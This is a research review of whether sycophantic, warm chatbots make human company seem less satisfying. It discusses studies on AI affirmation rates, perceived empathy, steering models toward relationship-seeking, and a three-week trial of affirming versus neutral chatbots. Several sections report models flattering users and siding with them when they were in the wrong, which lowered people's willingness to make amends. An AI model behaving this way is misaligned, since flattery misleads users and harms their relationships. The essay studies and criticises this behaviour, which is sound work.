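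In the last experiment, people who could switch between videos were more aware of what else they could be watching. Similarly, the woman who quarrelled with her sister might find her friend's company a little less absorbing with her phone on the table, because she is aware that she could be talking to the chatbot. This could happen even if she has never found the chatbot more satisfying than her friend.

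### A photograph and a person

People's opinion of a stranger in a photograph shifts easily because they have little to base it on. The students in 1980 had only one picture to go on, and three actresses were fresh in their minds. A man thinking about his wife has years of other evidence, and most of it isn't about her looks. He remembers how she treated him when he lost his job, and that she laughs at his jokes. Sixteen pictures of strangers add little to this, which may be why the large experiments found no effect on love or attraction.

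The woman's friendships are more like the marriage than the photograph. If she has known a friend for twenty years, one flat conversation after an evening with the chatbot probably won't change her opinion of that friend, but she may still enjoy the conversation less. Asking only how much she values the friend would miss this, so researchers need to ask about both the friendship and the conversation.

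If a new colleague asks the woman the same awkward question over their first coffee, she has no shared history to weigh against it, so she may not suggest meeting again. If affirming AI does make human company seem worse, the effect should therefore appear first with new acquaintances. That would be hardest on people who have moved to a new city or lost touch with old friends, and they are also likely to have the most use for a chatbot.

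## Does AI outdo people on the cues that make conversation rewarding?

The gull experiments showed that exaggerating a feature works only if the animal responds to that feature. So before comparing chatbots with friends, we need to know what people respond to in a conversation.

Psychologists who study close relationships use the term "perceived responsiveness" for the sense that someone understands, validates and cares about you. It is a good candidate for what makes conversation rewarding. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, measured each part by what a listener does. Listeners show understanding by paraphrasing what you said or asking to hear more, validation by agreeing with you or treating your feelings as reasonable, and care by offering comfort or help. According to *Can humans feel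 connected to AI?* (2026), perceived responsiveness also drives the connection people feel with chatbots.

Agreement is therefore only one ingredient of one part of responsiveness. If a friend says "you're so right" before the woman has finished describing the quarrel with her sister, the friend has agreed without understanding. Another friend might be responsive without taking her side, by hearing her out, saying that it must have hurt, and asking whether she ever told her sister that she minded. A reply can also validate people while contradicting them. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone says "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them.

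### How much more AI affirms people

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models more than 11,000 prompts and measured how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

This seems to be a gap in percentage points. The published figures for the three sets of prompts are 48% above people on general advice questions, 51% against zero on Reddit posts, and 47% on statements about harmful or dishonest acts. They average about 49, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If the gap is in percentage points, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of cases on general advice questions, compared with 39% for people.

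Both percentages exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so most of its replies neither endorsed nor criticised what the user was doing.

The Reddit posts came from a forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote, so the human score was zero by design. The models sided with the writer half the time, which is still striking. But forum users are strangers with no obligation to the writer, and a friend who has heard only one side of a quarrel would surely score above zero. The result held up when the team used paid online raters as the human baseline, but those raters were strangers too.

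The models were also from the same generation as GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced several times, so the percentages may be too high or too low for the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

The team's three experiments depend less on any particular model, because the researchers controlled whether the replies affirmed or disapproved. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

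| Experiment | People | Effect of affirmation on feeling right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. This may be because the other person's point of view came up less often in the affirming replies.

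The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles the woman's evening with her chatbot. People presumably have firmer views about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read about. The experiments lacked a neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more contrite.

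How much people liked the affirming replies is more relevant to the supernormal claim. People rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. In the live chat, the difference in quality ratings was less than half a point out of seven, so people thought nearly as well of a chatbot that told them they were wrong as of one that took their side.

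Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", which may give AI an advantage apart from how often it affirms people. When a friend says the sister was out of line, the woman can attribute it to loyalty, but the same judgment from a chatbot may feel like an outsider's. In one of the experiments, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

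### When people don't know who wrote the reply

To compare people and AI on overall responsiveness, researchers need replies from both to the same story. Ovsyannikova and colleagues wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from human writers and GPT-4. Other people then rated the replies for compassion from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written each one.

The first human writers were the five online volunteers, out of ten, whom research staff judged most compassionate. Their replies averaged 3.50, and the AI's averaged 4.08. The researchers then tried volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, whom they expected to be experts, but the AI's lead grew to 0.83 points. This reflects less badly on the volunteers than it seems to, because the crisis line had trained them for phone calls, where tone of voice and well-timed silence matter a lot.

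In the first experiment, AI's lead was also larger for bad experiences (0.85 points) than for good ones (0.32 points). Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that having a listener who already knows you may matter more when you share good news.

AI's lead also depends on the quality of the human writing. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, first compared AI with five undergraduate research assistants, who each had to write 40 sympathetic replies. Readers rated the AI replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. When the team switched to better human replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. In both cases, readers knew which replies came from AI.

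The psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. At a livestock fair, the average of hundreds of guesses about a cow's weight is closer than most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Similarly, a model trained on the writing of millions of people produces something like their average way of consoling someone, without any one person's clumsiness. On this account, the AI's replies are consistently free of the usual mistakes, but they are no more understanding than what a person could write.

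This makes AI less likely to be a supernormal stimulus, but in Parducci's model it could still raise people's standards just by matching their best conversations.

### When people do know

Outside experiments, people usually know they are talking to AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of that knowledge in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told some of them that another person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did.

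In the first of the nine studies, the label's effect on perceived empathy was d = 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated it with a newer model and 272 people and found d = 0.47. Even the replies labelled as AI averaged over 8 out of 10. A similar experiment, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found d = 0.27 for the perceived empathy of health advice. All three effects are small to medium.

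To see whether the label outweighs AI's better wording, we need both effects on the same scale. Ovsyannikova and colleagues provide this, because they randomly assigned some raters to see who had written each reply:

| Human writers | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selected online volunteers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The labels removed a little over half of the lead. But these raters were judging replies to somebody else. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation of their own and rated the reply they got. AI's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but learning that a reply came from AI reduced that feeling by about the same amount, so with accurate labels people felt about as heard by AI as by a person.

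Whether a reply is labeled as human or AI matters more for some parts of responsiveness than for others. When Rubin and colleagues had the model focus on showing understanding, participants rated its replies almost the same under either label. When it focused on expressing shared feelings or care, they clearly preferred the replies they thought were human, as Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains. This makes sense, because a good paraphrase shows that your story was processed correctly, whatever wrote it, while "I'm so sorry" means little unless it comes from someone who feels sorry.

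In another of Ovsyannikova's experiments, raters knew that AI had written half the replies and still scored those replies higher than the crisis volunteers' on all three parts, with the largest lead on care. But they were judging how caring a message to a stranger sounded, and it is easier to accept that a machine's message sounds caring than to believe that the machine cares about you.

Labelling support as coming from AI makes it more appealing in one respect, because people worry less about being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 600 people imagine arriving late for work and listen to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about how it felt, then heard a supportive message that supposedly came from either a coworker or an AI. The message was identical, but people who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (d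 = 0.44) and less anxious (d = 0.57). A second study added a third group, who thought the message came from a stranger on a hotline. They feared judgement about as much as the coworker group and more than the AI group, so the fear wasn't just about facing a colleague the next day.

Both studies date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and people who now know chatbots well may see them differently. But in a 2023 study where people had live conversations about their own bad encounters, they also feared judgement less with AI. The woman might therefore tell the chatbot something about the quarrel that she would be ashamed to tell her friend.

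The AI label also doesn't protect people's judgement. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, half the participants thought a person had written the reply. They trusted it more, but affirmation had about the same effect on both groups, making them feel more right and less willing to make amends.

That experiment also allows a rough comparison between an AI that takes your side and a person who doesn't. Affirmation raised the rated quality of a reply by 0.90 points, and labeling the reply as human raised it by 0.64. An affirming AI would therefore be rated slightly higher than a disapproving person, and an affirming person would be rated higher than both. The person was an anonymous stranger, and a longtime friend would probably do better.

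### Where each has the advantage

The comparison so far has covered single messages, but people also value aspects of company that a message can't contain. The evidence for these varies a lot.

| Cue | Who has the advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and patience | AI | Obvious from how it works |
| Validation | AI | Measured, but only against strangers |
| Words that show understanding | AI, by a modest amount | Measured, but only against strangers |
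| Freedom from judgement | AI | Measured |
| Sense of being cared for | People | Measured through the effect of labels |
| Attention that someone chose to give | People | Partly measured |
| Being known over time | People | Mostly argument |
| Reciprocity | People | Mostly argument |
| Touch and shared stakes | People | Obvious from what AI lacks |

Availability may be AI's largest advantage, and it doesn't depend on AI exaggerating anything a friend would say. "I can text an AI at 2 a.m.," the psychologist Desmond Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, adding that it is never tired and always patient. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI can also simulate empathy without human biases. A friend who has never liked your sister, for instance, may not be the fairest listener when you talk about her.

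But a friend's limited time is part of what makes her attention valuable. Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that we take empathy as evidence about the future. A friend who gives up an evening to hear about the quarrel has shown that she will probably turn up when the father goes into hospital. A chatbot gives up nothing to listen, so its attention is not evidence that it will help later.

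Some of the evidence supports this. Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. Some waited just to have a person read their story, even though they would get no reply, so the wording of a reply can't explain their choice.

Wenger and colleagues found that readers thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the undergraduates had. But perceived effort was more strongly linked to feeling heard when the reply came from a person. Each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a 1.09-point increase in feeling heard for human replies and a 0.72-point increase for AI replies.

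Being known is harder to test. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley on a French trial of chatbot conversations. Epley said that talking to a chatbot lacks "that sense of being known by another person" because "there's nothing there" to do the knowing. But people who feel understood may not care whether anything is there, and Rubin's results for understanding suggest as much.

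A chatbot with a record of past conversations may recall more facts about the woman than her friend does, but nearly all of them came from the woman herself. Her friend has met the sister, and may remember that the woman started the same fight with her sister ten years ago.

Reciprocity is missing for a similar reason. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), a review based on more than fifty years of research on close relationships, accepts that people and chatbots, like people in close relationships, talk often and about many things and influence each other. But a chatbot makes only superficial requests, so its user never has to negotiate with it or give something up for it. The review counts those burdens among the benefits of a relationship. Because they are not always pleasant at the time, someone who judges an evening by how easy it was may see their absence as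 an advantage of the chatbot.

### The plaster egg

AI outdoes people on some of these cues and falls short on others. It affirms people far more than strangers do, never loses patience, and is available at any hour. Its replies show understanding somewhat better than most people's short written messages do. It offers less care and commitment than an ordinary friend. Nobody has compared its replies with those from the recipient's own friends.

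Unlike a bird sitting on a plaster egg, which can't know there is no chick inside, the woman knows her chatbot is software. She values its care less because of this, but knowing it hardly affects whether she feels understood and may make her less afraid of being judged. The egg is therefore a fairly good comparison for understanding and validation, but a poor one for care.

People's choices don't look much like the bird's either. Wenger and colleagues repeatedly gave participants a choice between sympathy from a person and sympathy from AI, with both equally available. Participants picked the person 57% to 62% of the time in three experiments, even though they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose them. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same paradox across the wider research. In Berridge's terms, people liked the AI's replies more but wanted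 the human ones more, which is almost the reverse of addiction. However, the preference was mild, and in daily life AI is usually easier to reach than a friend, who may be asleep at midnight.

The chatbot could plausibly make the friend seem worse if the woman judges her mainly by how quickly and smoothly she responds to a complaint, but not if the woman judges her by whether she would drive across town to help with the father, which a chatbot can't do.

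## Does more warmth keep adding appeal, and does the appeal last?

The gull experiments don't show whether a chatbot's appeal keeps rising as it gets warmer or peaks at some point. The appeal may also wear off with use, which would make the chatbot less likely to seem better company than the user's friends for long. To find out, researchers need to vary a chatbot's warmth by measured amounts and track people's reactions over time.

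Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how "relationship-seeking" a model was. A relationship-seeking model shows personality, humour and emotion, claims to have had its own experiences, confides in the user and acts as if it were personally invested in them.

### Adjusting a model's warmth

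The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it written instructions, but it is hard to increase warmth in even steps this way, and users can override the instructions. In the team's tests, chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking when simulated users asked them to change their manner partway through a conversation.

The team used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model picks its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at one of these layers to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It works like this:

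1. The team had AI models write thousands of sample conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one.
2. They trained a vector, v, for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Adding v made the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.
3. During each conversation, they replaced the model's numbers at that layer, h, with h + λv, where λ is the dose.

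At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. The team adds one full copy of the vector at +1 and half a copy at +0.5. At −1, they subtract a full copy, which makes the model cold and formal. These units are arbitrary, so +1 isn't the warmest a model could be. The team also tried +1.5 and −1.5, but the model then did worse on other tasks.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated models at different steering strengths (λ). As λ rose, they rated the models as steadily more relationship-seeking but about equally coherent. Simulated requests asking the steered models to change their manner shifted them by less than 0.25 points.

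### Four weeks of conversations

Kirk and colleagues then recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed feelings and personal problems, and the other half debated UK policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions. The team didn't randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between settings.

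The table compares the warm models (+0.5 and +1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) on scales from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Average lead of the warm models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | Lead stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
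| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 at the end | – |

### A peak at half strength

Appeal didn't keep rising with warmth. People found the model most engaging at a warmth level of +0.5 and less engaging at +1. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at +0.5.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. The drop may also come from particular ingredients of relationship-seeking, just as the stripes accounted for most of the rod's appeal to gull chicks. Kirk and colleagues increased all the ingredients together. People might enjoy more and more humour but recoil when software talks about its childhood. A company could then keep the humour and remove the talk of childhood, and appeal would rise for longer. The trial shows that people can have too much of this mixture,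 but not that warmth itself has a limit.

The trial also gives little support to Mishra's concern that a chatbot becomes more compelling as it adapts to its user. Giving the model memory of earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging or likeable people found it, although they clearly noticed the memory.

To see where commercial products fall on the curve, the team had an AI model score 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, between ordinary Llama and the observed peak at 0.5. The team tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 on the warm side, so the true peak could be somewhat lower or higher.

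Scores had been rising by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. In the team's tests, raising λ by one unit raised scores by about 2.4 points, so the trend equals roughly 0.4 units of λ a year. If it had continued, the median 2026 model would have a λ near 0.7, possibly past the peak. This is a rough extrapolation, and companies have a reason to stop adding warmth once users start to dislike it.

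### Warmth and agreement

A chatbot can seek a relationship without always affirming the user. It can joke with the woman and ask about her day, then tell her that she owes her sister an apology. In the policy debates, the AI argued for a fixed position whatever the participant thought. But steering the model to be more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, raising its score on standard sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial therefore can't show how much of the appeal came from warmth and how much from agreement.

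Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, varied affirmation more directly. They had 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, then rate AI replies that ranged from critical to gushing. People trusted the neutral or mildly affirming replies most and thought them the most competent. They usually found the mildly affirming replies warmest too, except in personal relationship conflicts, such as the woman's quarrel with her sister, where perceived warmth rose again for the most gushing replies.

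Those participants were judging replies to somebody else's problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging system themselves, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best. Yu and Rau's most affirming replies also contained lavish praise, so obvious flattery may put people off more than agreement does. If so, an AI that takes the user's side without lavish praise could stay appealing at levels of affirmation where a gushing one doesn't.

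### The lead shrinks

In the first conversation, the warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise in the cold models' ratings. General boredom with the study can't explain this, because it should have lowered both sets of ratings.

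The warm models' own decline was only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, which is mild habituation. The feeling of being understood matters more, because it is the cue that AI supposedly exaggerates. It fell by an average of 1.7 points a week across all settings, and faster with warmer models.

People were in a slightly better mood after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

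A warm chatbot could still be a supernormal stimulus in Tinbergen's sense even if people get used to it, since gull chicks also lost interest in their favourite model when they saw it too often. But habituation makes the chatbot more like a novelty than a lasting reward, and so less likely to devalue human company for long. Sympathy that feels more ordinary by the fourth week sets a lower standard for the woman's friends.

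Participants with warm models placed their AI 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and this difference held steady from the first week onwards. The average participant still saw the AI more as a tool than a friend. But people mainly compare things they put in the same category, so warmth could encourage them to compare the chatbot with friends even after it has become less exciting.

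### Wanting more while liking less

While the warm models became less engaging, people became sadder when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the conversations more while liking them less, the pattern that Berridge and Robinson describe in addiction.

They also looked for the pattern in individuals. For each person, they estimated whether liking (how engaging and likeable the AI was) and wanting (sadness at the end of the week) rose or fell over the month:

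| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The most common result was healthy by this measure, with liking and wanting rising together. The worrying group is the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The team calculated that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, that difference implies that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with 21% with cold ones, so warmth can't account for most of these cases.

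Personal conversations with a warm model, the combination most like an AI companion, had a larger effect. Compared with policy debates with a cold model, they produced one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18%.

The percentages make these categories look more precise than they are. Any rise in sadness, however small, counted as more wanting. The team asked about sadness only four times, so feeling sad on one Friday could have put someone in the worrying group. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

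Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting, which Berridge and colleagues infer from approach and effort. Participants were paid to talk to the AI on a fixed schedule, so the team couldn't observe whether they would have sought it out more often. The closest measure was a choice at the end between leaving at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But some may have said goodbye only to be polite. People did so fairly often even with the coldest model, and the overall difference between warm and cold models wasn't significant.

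People's stated wish for future companionship is probably the best evidence of wanting. That wish was stronger after a month of using a warm model, but a single session had no detectable effect on it a month later.

Some people outside experiments do become strongly attached to AI. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. But a review of 12 studies, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, concluded that the evidence doesn't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues call the worrying profile "dependency", so they are using a strong word for people who became a little sadder to stop using the AI and a little less impressed by it.

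### After the first month

Few studies have followed people for longer. In a 2024 experiment, 89 adults used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as managing stress and talking through personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as normal. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the 149 participants a year later. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of eight outcomes, including dependence on AI, after the team corrected for the number of tests. The largest gap was in loneliness, which was higher among those assigned the chatbot (6.4 against 5.6 on a scale from 3 to 9), but with this many tests it could easily be chance.

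Across both groups, self-rated dependence rose from 6.0 to 6.9 over about 14 months, on a scale from 5 to 20, while positive attitudes to AI fell slightly. This looks like wanting without liking. But negative attitudes fell slightly more, so AI may just have become an ordinary part of life. And the survey questions were about AI in general, not about how much people enjoyed their conversations with it.

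Other evidence suggests that many people have no strong desire to keep using AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* resurveyed 439 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after about a year and found that 108 had stopped using chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, so the true share who stopped may be quite different. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

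Even among heavier users, chatbot use may differ from drug addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found no sign of classic tolerance, in which users need more and more time to get the same effect. Users more often broadened what they did with the chatbots. Some people might keep a fading reward interesting this way, which would limit how far habituation protects them.

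### What the health questionnaires missed

After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). With this many participants, any average effect was probably no larger than about 0.1. People who discussed personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, so the gap may be due more to the policy debates helping a little than to the personal conversations doing harm.

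These results concern the effect of warmth, not of using AI at all, because people at every warmth setting talked to a chatbot each weekday. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that people who gave up AI became less lonely than a comparison group. The reduction was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but didn't depend on their usual daily time with AI. This finding and the earlier results could both be right if a cold chatbot takes up as much of someone's time as a warm one.

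The emotional health score came mainly from questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The social health score combined a loneliness questionnaire with questions about how many relatives and friends people are in touch with, can confide in and could call on for help. Neither score measures how much people enjoy their friends' company. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the woman could have reported as many close friends at the end as at the start, and no more loneliness, even if she had begun to find evenings with them dull. Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a randomised trial that comes closer to measuring enjoyment, by testing whether prolonged AI use changes how people perceive one another.

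## Does affirming AI lower satisfaction with human company?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, in five experiments with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. In the longest, people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with an affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with a neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The studies of gulls, yoghurt and centrefolds could address this third step of the argument only by analogy.

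### Three versions of one chatbot

Every version used the same model, a November 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the affirming version, the team instructed the model to agree with the user's views and support them.

The neutral version took more work because language models tend to agree with users even unprompted. The model first drafted each reply without any instruction about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any remaining validating language. The challenging version used the neutral version's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

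The team confirmed that the versions behaved differently by running benchmark tests, having an AI judge score a sample of conversations, and asking participants how validating or challenging their chatbot had been. Because all the versions used the same model, differences in knowledge or fluency can't easily explain the results. But the neutral replies went through an editing pass that the affirming ones didn't, which may have removed some warmth along with the agreement.

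*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary model with versions instructed to be objective or sycophantic, and found that the ordinary model was already considerably sycophantic. Most commercial chatbots therefore probably fall between the affirming and neutral versions used in the experiments. If so, switching from an ordinary chatbot to an always-affirming one should make less difference than the experiments suggest.

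### Support that people want from friends

The first two studies were about what kinds of support people want, and from whom. In the first, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Half then rated how important it would be to get each of four kinds of support from someone close to them, and the other half did the same for an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with the affirming or the neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave.

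| Kind of support | Valued more from someone close than from AI (d) | Rated higher from affirming than from neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

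Affirmation added most to the emotional and esteem support that people mainly want from friends and family, and made no detectable difference to how informative the chatbot seemed. If people judge an evening with a friend by how understood and valued they feel, the affirming chatbot competes with friends to provide those feelings. But the second column compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that the affirming one gave as much support as a friend would have.

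### Expecting friends to be harder work

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to about their situation, then discussed it with one of the two chatbots. They then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. People who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.27). Both effects were slightly larger when the person they named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

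This is the evidence for the claim in the paper's title that sycophantic AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful". Just after a single chat, people in the third study predicted how much effort it would take to talk to the friend. None of them went on to have that conversation and report how much effort it took. The potato-chip experiment showed that such predictions are a poor guide to experience.

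A wrong expectation can still change what someone does. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might not ring her friend if she expects to spend half an hour explaining herself. She might also not ring because she feels she has talked enough, even if she expects to enjoy the call. In that second case, the AI would displace her friend's company without devaluing it.

### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth and most important study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,364 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to the affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week for three weeks, each on a topic they chose from a list of 16. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

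About 84% of the people with chatbots completed all 12 sessions, and dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the versions. Participants weren't told which version they had, so they were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The main differences between the affirming and neutral groups were:

| Outcome | Affirming compared with neutral (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
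| Preference for close friends and family over AI for advice | 0.33 weaker | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.26 lower | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | −0.05 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.18 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.09 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above the people one knows | 0.14 | 0.080 |

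Participants who used the affirming chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. How understood people felt by the chatbot predicted it best, followed by how helpful they found the conversations.

The drop in satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points. The published effect size (d = 0.26) divides that difference by the standard deviation of people's average ratings over the three weeks. Single weekly ratings vary more than these averages, so using their standard deviation instead would give a d closer to 0.2. Even with a d of 0.26, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the affirming group only about 57% of the time. Both groups' average ratings were also well above the midpoint of the scale. But satisfaction may have changed more for a minority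 of people, which an average would not show.

The study found a change in how people rated the company of others but no sign that they withdrew from it, at least over three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot spent about as much time with others as people with the neutral one.

More surprisingly, they felt about as understood by other people. If a chatbot raises the standard for being understood, friends should seem less understanding, and this was one of the four primary outcomes the study was mainly designed to test. However, the published effect size (d = −0.18) and p-value (0.295) don't fit together well. With about 340 people in each group, that effect size would normally give a p-value of about 0.02, while that p-value fits a d of about −0.08. Even if the smaller effect is right, the margin of error allows for a true drop of about 0.2, roughly the size of the drop in satisfaction.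 So the study neither shows nor rules out that people felt less understood by their friends.

The results on self-image also differ from some earlier work. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people talked with a chatbot about political issues such as gun control. People may find agreement about politics more flattering than agreement about whether to skip a friend's party, or the effect may fade between the conversation and a survey at the end of three weeks.

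Participants felt more understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the affirming version. In Kirk's four-week trial, the feeling declined, and did so faster with warmer models. The two trials used different models, questions and conversation topics, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. But the conflict weakens the argument that people will get used to the chatbot's sympathy and so stop holding their friends to a higher standard.

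### Choosing between the three

In the fifth study, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the affirming, neutral and challenging versions, which were labelled only A, B and C. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the affirming version, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two. People who chose the affirming version felt that it understood them best, but were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version tended to value its objectivity.

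Participants had only three exchanges, enough for little more than a first impression, and they couldn't choose to talk to a person instead. The result mainly shows that offering a less affirming setting won't be enough to move most people away from affirmation.

It is also unclear what "understood" means in these studies. A reader of Techno Sapiens' newsletter *New study*, which discussed the research, drew a comparison with toddlers who insist that anyone who really understood their request would say yes. If adults also partly mistake agreement for understanding, a friend who fully understands the woman's situation but thinks she was unfair to her sister will score low on both understanding and agreement.

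### How firm is the satisfaction result?

Before the study, the researchers registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They therefore didn't add the question after seeing the results, but it wasn't one of the four primary outcomes. Of those, only the one about where people go for advice showed a significant effect.

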